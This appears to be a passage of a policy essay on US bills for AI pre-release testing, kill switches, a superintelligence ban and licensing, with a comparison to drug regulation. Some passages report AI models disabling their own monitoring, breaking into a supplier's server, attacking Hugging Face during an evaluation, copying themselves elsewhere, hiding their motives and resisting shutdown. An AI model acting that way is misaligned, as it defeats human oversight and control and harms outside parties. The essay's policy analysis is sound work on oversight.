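Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed two ways to replace the voluntary 30-day review with a legal duty. The later bill would create an AI safety board and reportedly require developers to give access to a model at least 45 days before release. Developers would also have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there were an imminent threat to national security.

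The July bill is similar but has a shorter wait. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, developers would have to register frontier models and give the NSA the weights at least 21 days before release. A company that didn't comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available.

The government would have to charge much more than that minimum to deter a large developer. In the earlier example, a developer with $20 billion in revenue gained about $15 million by releasing a model a week early. Skipping the 21-day wait would gain it about $46 million, which equals 460 days of minimum fines.

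The July bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) covers any model that shows, or could be modified to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to national security, the economy or public health. It has no computing threshold, so it would cover an efficiently trained model that such a threshold would miss. But developers would need to know what counts as a high level, and someone would have to keep that standard up to date.

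The bill also does not create a licensing system. *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, a guide by the law firm King & Spalding, points out that the NSA could test a model and advise the developer, but could not block the release or require fixes. A developer could therefore comply with the law without following the NSA's advice.

### One release on the 45-day timetable

Suppose a developer wants to release a new agent on 15 April 2027 and must comply with the 45-day rule. The testers can advise but can't refuse permission, as in the July bill.

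| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer gives the government access, on the last day the rule allows |
| 13 March | Testers find that the agent can switch off its own monitoring |
| 25 March | The developer finishes retraining the agent to fix the fault |
| 5 April | In an internal test, the agent gets into a supplier's server |
| 8 April | A report on the break-in is due if it is an imminent national security threat |
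| 15 April | Planned release |
| 5 May | A report on the break-in is due if it is an ordinary incident |
| 9 May | Earliest release if retraining restarted the 45 days |

Retraining would cause the most delay. If the law treated the repaired agent as a new model, fixing the fault would delay the developer by 24 days, which would give it a reason to leave the fault in place. But if retraining never restarted the review period, a developer could submit a harmless early version and release something quite different. A short second check, limited to what had changed, would avoid most of both problems.

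The incident deadline is also flawed because it can fall after release. An ordinary report on the break-in would be due 20 days after the agent went on sale. The same could happen with any ordinary incident in the last month before release, when the government most needs to know. Requiring developers to report every outstanding incident before release would fix this without shortening the deadline at other times.

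### Two kinds of kill switch

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch. Under his AI Emergency Button Act, the company would decide when to use it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The bill addresses a company's ability to stop its model but does much less to ensure that the company uses it when doing so would lose money.

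Two House members, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give that decision to the government as well. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is unusually specific:

- Companies covered: those that offer a covered system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.
- Systems covered: those whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices.
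- Trigger: an incident outside testing, such as a model interfering with a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage.
- Decision: the secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA, may order a proportionate response, from cutting off some users to a complete shutdown.
- Appeal: the company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the secretary has five days to answer. It can also go to a federal appeals court, but must obey in the meantime.
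- Penalty: up to $20 million for each day that a company disobeys an order, and up to $2 million a day for other violations.

Anthropic had none of these published triggers or deadlines when the Commerce Department restricted its models in June. The maximum fine is also large enough for developers to take seriously. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue and a 40% profit margin makes a profit of about $22 million a day, so a $20 million fine would take nearly all of one day's profit.

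A threshold in dollars changes as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second rents for $2 an hour. Then $100 million buys:

(4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600 ÷ 2) × 10⁸ ≈ 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations

If the rental price fell to $1, the threshold would double to about 1.4 × 10²⁶, and no official would have to decide that the larger models were safe. The bill addresses this by requiring the secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year.

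The exclusion for testing is harder to defend. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so this bill may have the same gap as SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a "controlled environment", and officials could argue that an agent loose on the internet is no longer in one. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The draft is dated 13 July. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced it ten days later, in the same week that OpenAI disclosed the attack, so Lieu and Moran may not have known about it when they wrote the exclusion.

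A kill switch may also fail. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models have already tried to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives and disable their shutdown mechanisms. Cutting the power to a company's own servers would not stop a copy running on someone else's. The House bill would let CISA inspect a company's premises to check that a shutdown had worked, but this would help only if the inspectors knew where to look.

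### How two senators stopped the bills

Kennedy and Warner both asked the Senate to pass their bills by unanimous consent. This procedure skips the usual debate and vote, but any one senator can stop it.

Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected to Kennedy's bill. He argued that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and asked whether doctors would have to put a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, but Kennedy rejected it as another delay. The next day, Paul told reporters that imposing rules on a whole industry in a single day would be "crazy", according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

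Paul's worry about prescription software is an argument for a narrower bill. The House bill's two thresholds would exclude almost every doctor's software supplier, though a small product built on a large company's model would stop working if the government shut that model down. His complaint about procedure is harder to answer, since a bill with criminal or very large financial consequences should have hearings. But Congress had been discussing AI rules since at least 2023 without passing any on how companies develop AI.

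Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked Warner's bill on 29 September, the day the White House accord was signed. Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee and had proposed a year earlier letting AI companies seek temporary exemptions from federal rules. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that Warner would keep pressing for the bill but expected Congress to be away until after the November elections.

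A single objection doesn't show that a majority opposes a bill, but other evidence suggests that these bills lacked support. Kennedy told Fox News there was "no appetite" among Senate Republicans for regulating AI. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that separate talks between the parties had stalled by late September and that it was unclear whether they would produce a bill before the election.

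### The proposed ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. They use the word in its usual sense, unlike the federal agencies that now call all AI "super intelligence". Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, define it as either of two things:

- a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so
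- a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government

Advanced AI development would also pause until a new federal agency had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor advanced systems at every stage, so the bill would avoid the gap around testing. The agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as unauthorised cyberattacks, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means the government would dissolve them.

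The first definition could cover current models, which already match skilled people on many tasks in programming, mathematics and writing. A prosecutor could argue that those tasks make up a "broad range". *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason magazine, November 2026) makes this objection. If it is right, the definition is already out of date, because it covers models that were not the sponsors' main concern. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

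A capability test that listed tasks and a score for each would be clearer, though developers could then train a model to score just below the limit. The second definition better describes what the sponsors fear, but nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government.

The ban's chances in this Congress are very poor. Reason reported that Casar has since made a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress. It would cover recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. One difficulty is that AI already writes much of the code at leading developers, so the law would have to say when ordinary help with programming becomes self-improvement.

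### Licensing as a design

Under a licensing system, a developer must show that a model is safe enough and get a regulator's approval before training or releasing it. The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it was when Anthropic's quick biology tests could not establish how dangerous some models were. A licensing regulator would refuse such a model for lack of proof that it was safe, but a regulator that had to prove danger would have to allow it.

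Approval before release is simpler because people can test the finished model. Approval before training could prevent an accident in the laboratory, but neither the regulator nor the developer would yet know what the model will be able to do. The regulator would have to judge the developer's precautions instead, such as its security and its ability to shut the model down. California's vetoed SB 1047 used part of this approach. It would have required a safety protocol before training and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

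Several proposals in Washington come close to licensing:

- The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make developers above a computing threshold submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before sale (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).
- Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies, but would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.
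- Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has called for a new agency and the certification of new models, according to Semafor.

#### The comparison with drugs

Before a company tests a new drug on people in the United States, it must submit a plan for the trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It can usually begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. After the trials, it can't sell the drug until the FDA decides that the evidence shows the drug is safe and effective.

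The second rule was once much weaker. In 1960, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. When a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. Doctors in Europe and Australia then discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in 1962. Congress changed the law that year to require the FDA's approval before a new drug could be sold. Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the American market, but a less persistent reviewer might have let the deadline pass. Warner's July bill would give the NSA less power than Kelsey had, because the NSA couldn't extend its deadline.

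AI differs from drugs in several ways that weaken the comparison. An approved drug remains the same chemical, whereas a developer may update a model every few weeks or connect it to new tools. Drug trials can also rely on statistics in a way that model tests can't. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. But a model that withstands 3,000 jailbreak attempts may still fail on the next one, because attackers, unlike patients, deliberately look for a method that works and learn from one another.

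Drug regulators also weigh a medicine's risks against its benefits for a particular disease, so they may accept severe side effects from a cancer treatment that they would reject in a headache pill. A general-purpose model has no single use to weigh against its risks. A regulator could instead license particular abilities or uses, such as unrestricted access for security researchers, which would be closer to how prescriptions work.

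### Objections to prior approval

Critics worry most about delay. The FDA aims to complete a standard review of a new drug about ten months after accepting the application. At METR's latest estimated rate, the time horizons of leading models would grow about sevenfold in ten months. Even during a 45-day wait, they would grow by 33%. However, a mandatory wait harms a developer less than a voluntary one because its competitors have to wait too. The public would still have to wait for the new model's benefits, but a regulator could reduce this problem by allowing a limited release during the review and checking small updates more quickly.

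Licensing could also protect large firms from competition, since they can afford lawyers and may help to write the rules. OpenAI says it wants national safety regulation, and its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, has called for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection". A sceptic would say that a market leader is asking for rules that smaller rivals can't meet. Revenue thresholds like the one in the House kill switch bill address this problem well for start-ups, but less well for a medium-sized company about to reach the threshold. Private influence over the rules is harder to prevent, but it isn't unique to licensing. Only selected companies saw the framework for the voluntary 30-day review, and a licensing law could at least require published criteria and reasons for each decision.

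The shortage of experts is probably the hardest practical problem. A regulator that can't understand the evidence will either approve or delay everything. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help the FDA hire reviewers, and a levy on the largest AI developers could help pay for AI experts in the same way. Another option is to license outside auditors. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a House proposal for audits by CAISI-licensed organisations, with a penalty of $1 million per violation. Industry critics call the audits too aggressive. From the other side, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override state laws immediately, while its similar private market for audits would take years to develop. The group also complains that developers would still decide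 whether to release a dangerous model.

In September, ARI (2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups in asking Senate leaders for government safety standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. That freedom would help states cover gaps while the federal regulator was still hiring. It would also leave developers with more than one set of rules, which supporters of pre-emption want to avoid.

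Requiring American approval would not stop a Chinese laboratory from training a model or anyone from downloading its weights. Warner argued in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) that the country could improve safety without losing the race to China. A licensing law can cover any company that sells in the United States, wherever it is based, and can require American developers to get approval before publishing weights, which cannot be recalled. Sanders and Casar would also seek international agreements and use export controls. None of these measures would stop a criminal from using weights that a foreign developer had already published.

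### Resilience

This limitation is a reason to protect society as well as to inspect models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and urge institutional reform. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what models can do. They also take the automation of AI research seriously, without assuming it will lead to superintelligence.

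Resilience measures include fixing flaws in hospital software before attackers find them, keeping backups that an AI agent can't delete, and screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences. They work whether an attacker uses an American model, a foreign one or no AI at all. They also don't require officials to predict which model will be dangerous, so they depend less on keeping a definition current.

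Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right that most of these bills neglect resilience. Warner's July bill is a partial exception, because it would set up incident databases and improve how people report and fix weaknesses. But resilience has the same incentive problem as voluntary safety work. A hospital that repairs its software pays to protect itself from a danger that somebody else created, and many hospitals have neither the money nor the staff. Resilience would also be a weak defence against an agent that found new flaws faster than anyone could repair them.

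Early access and resilience work better together. A 45-day warning helps a hospital prepare only if the government tells it what the new model can attack and someone is available to make the repairs.
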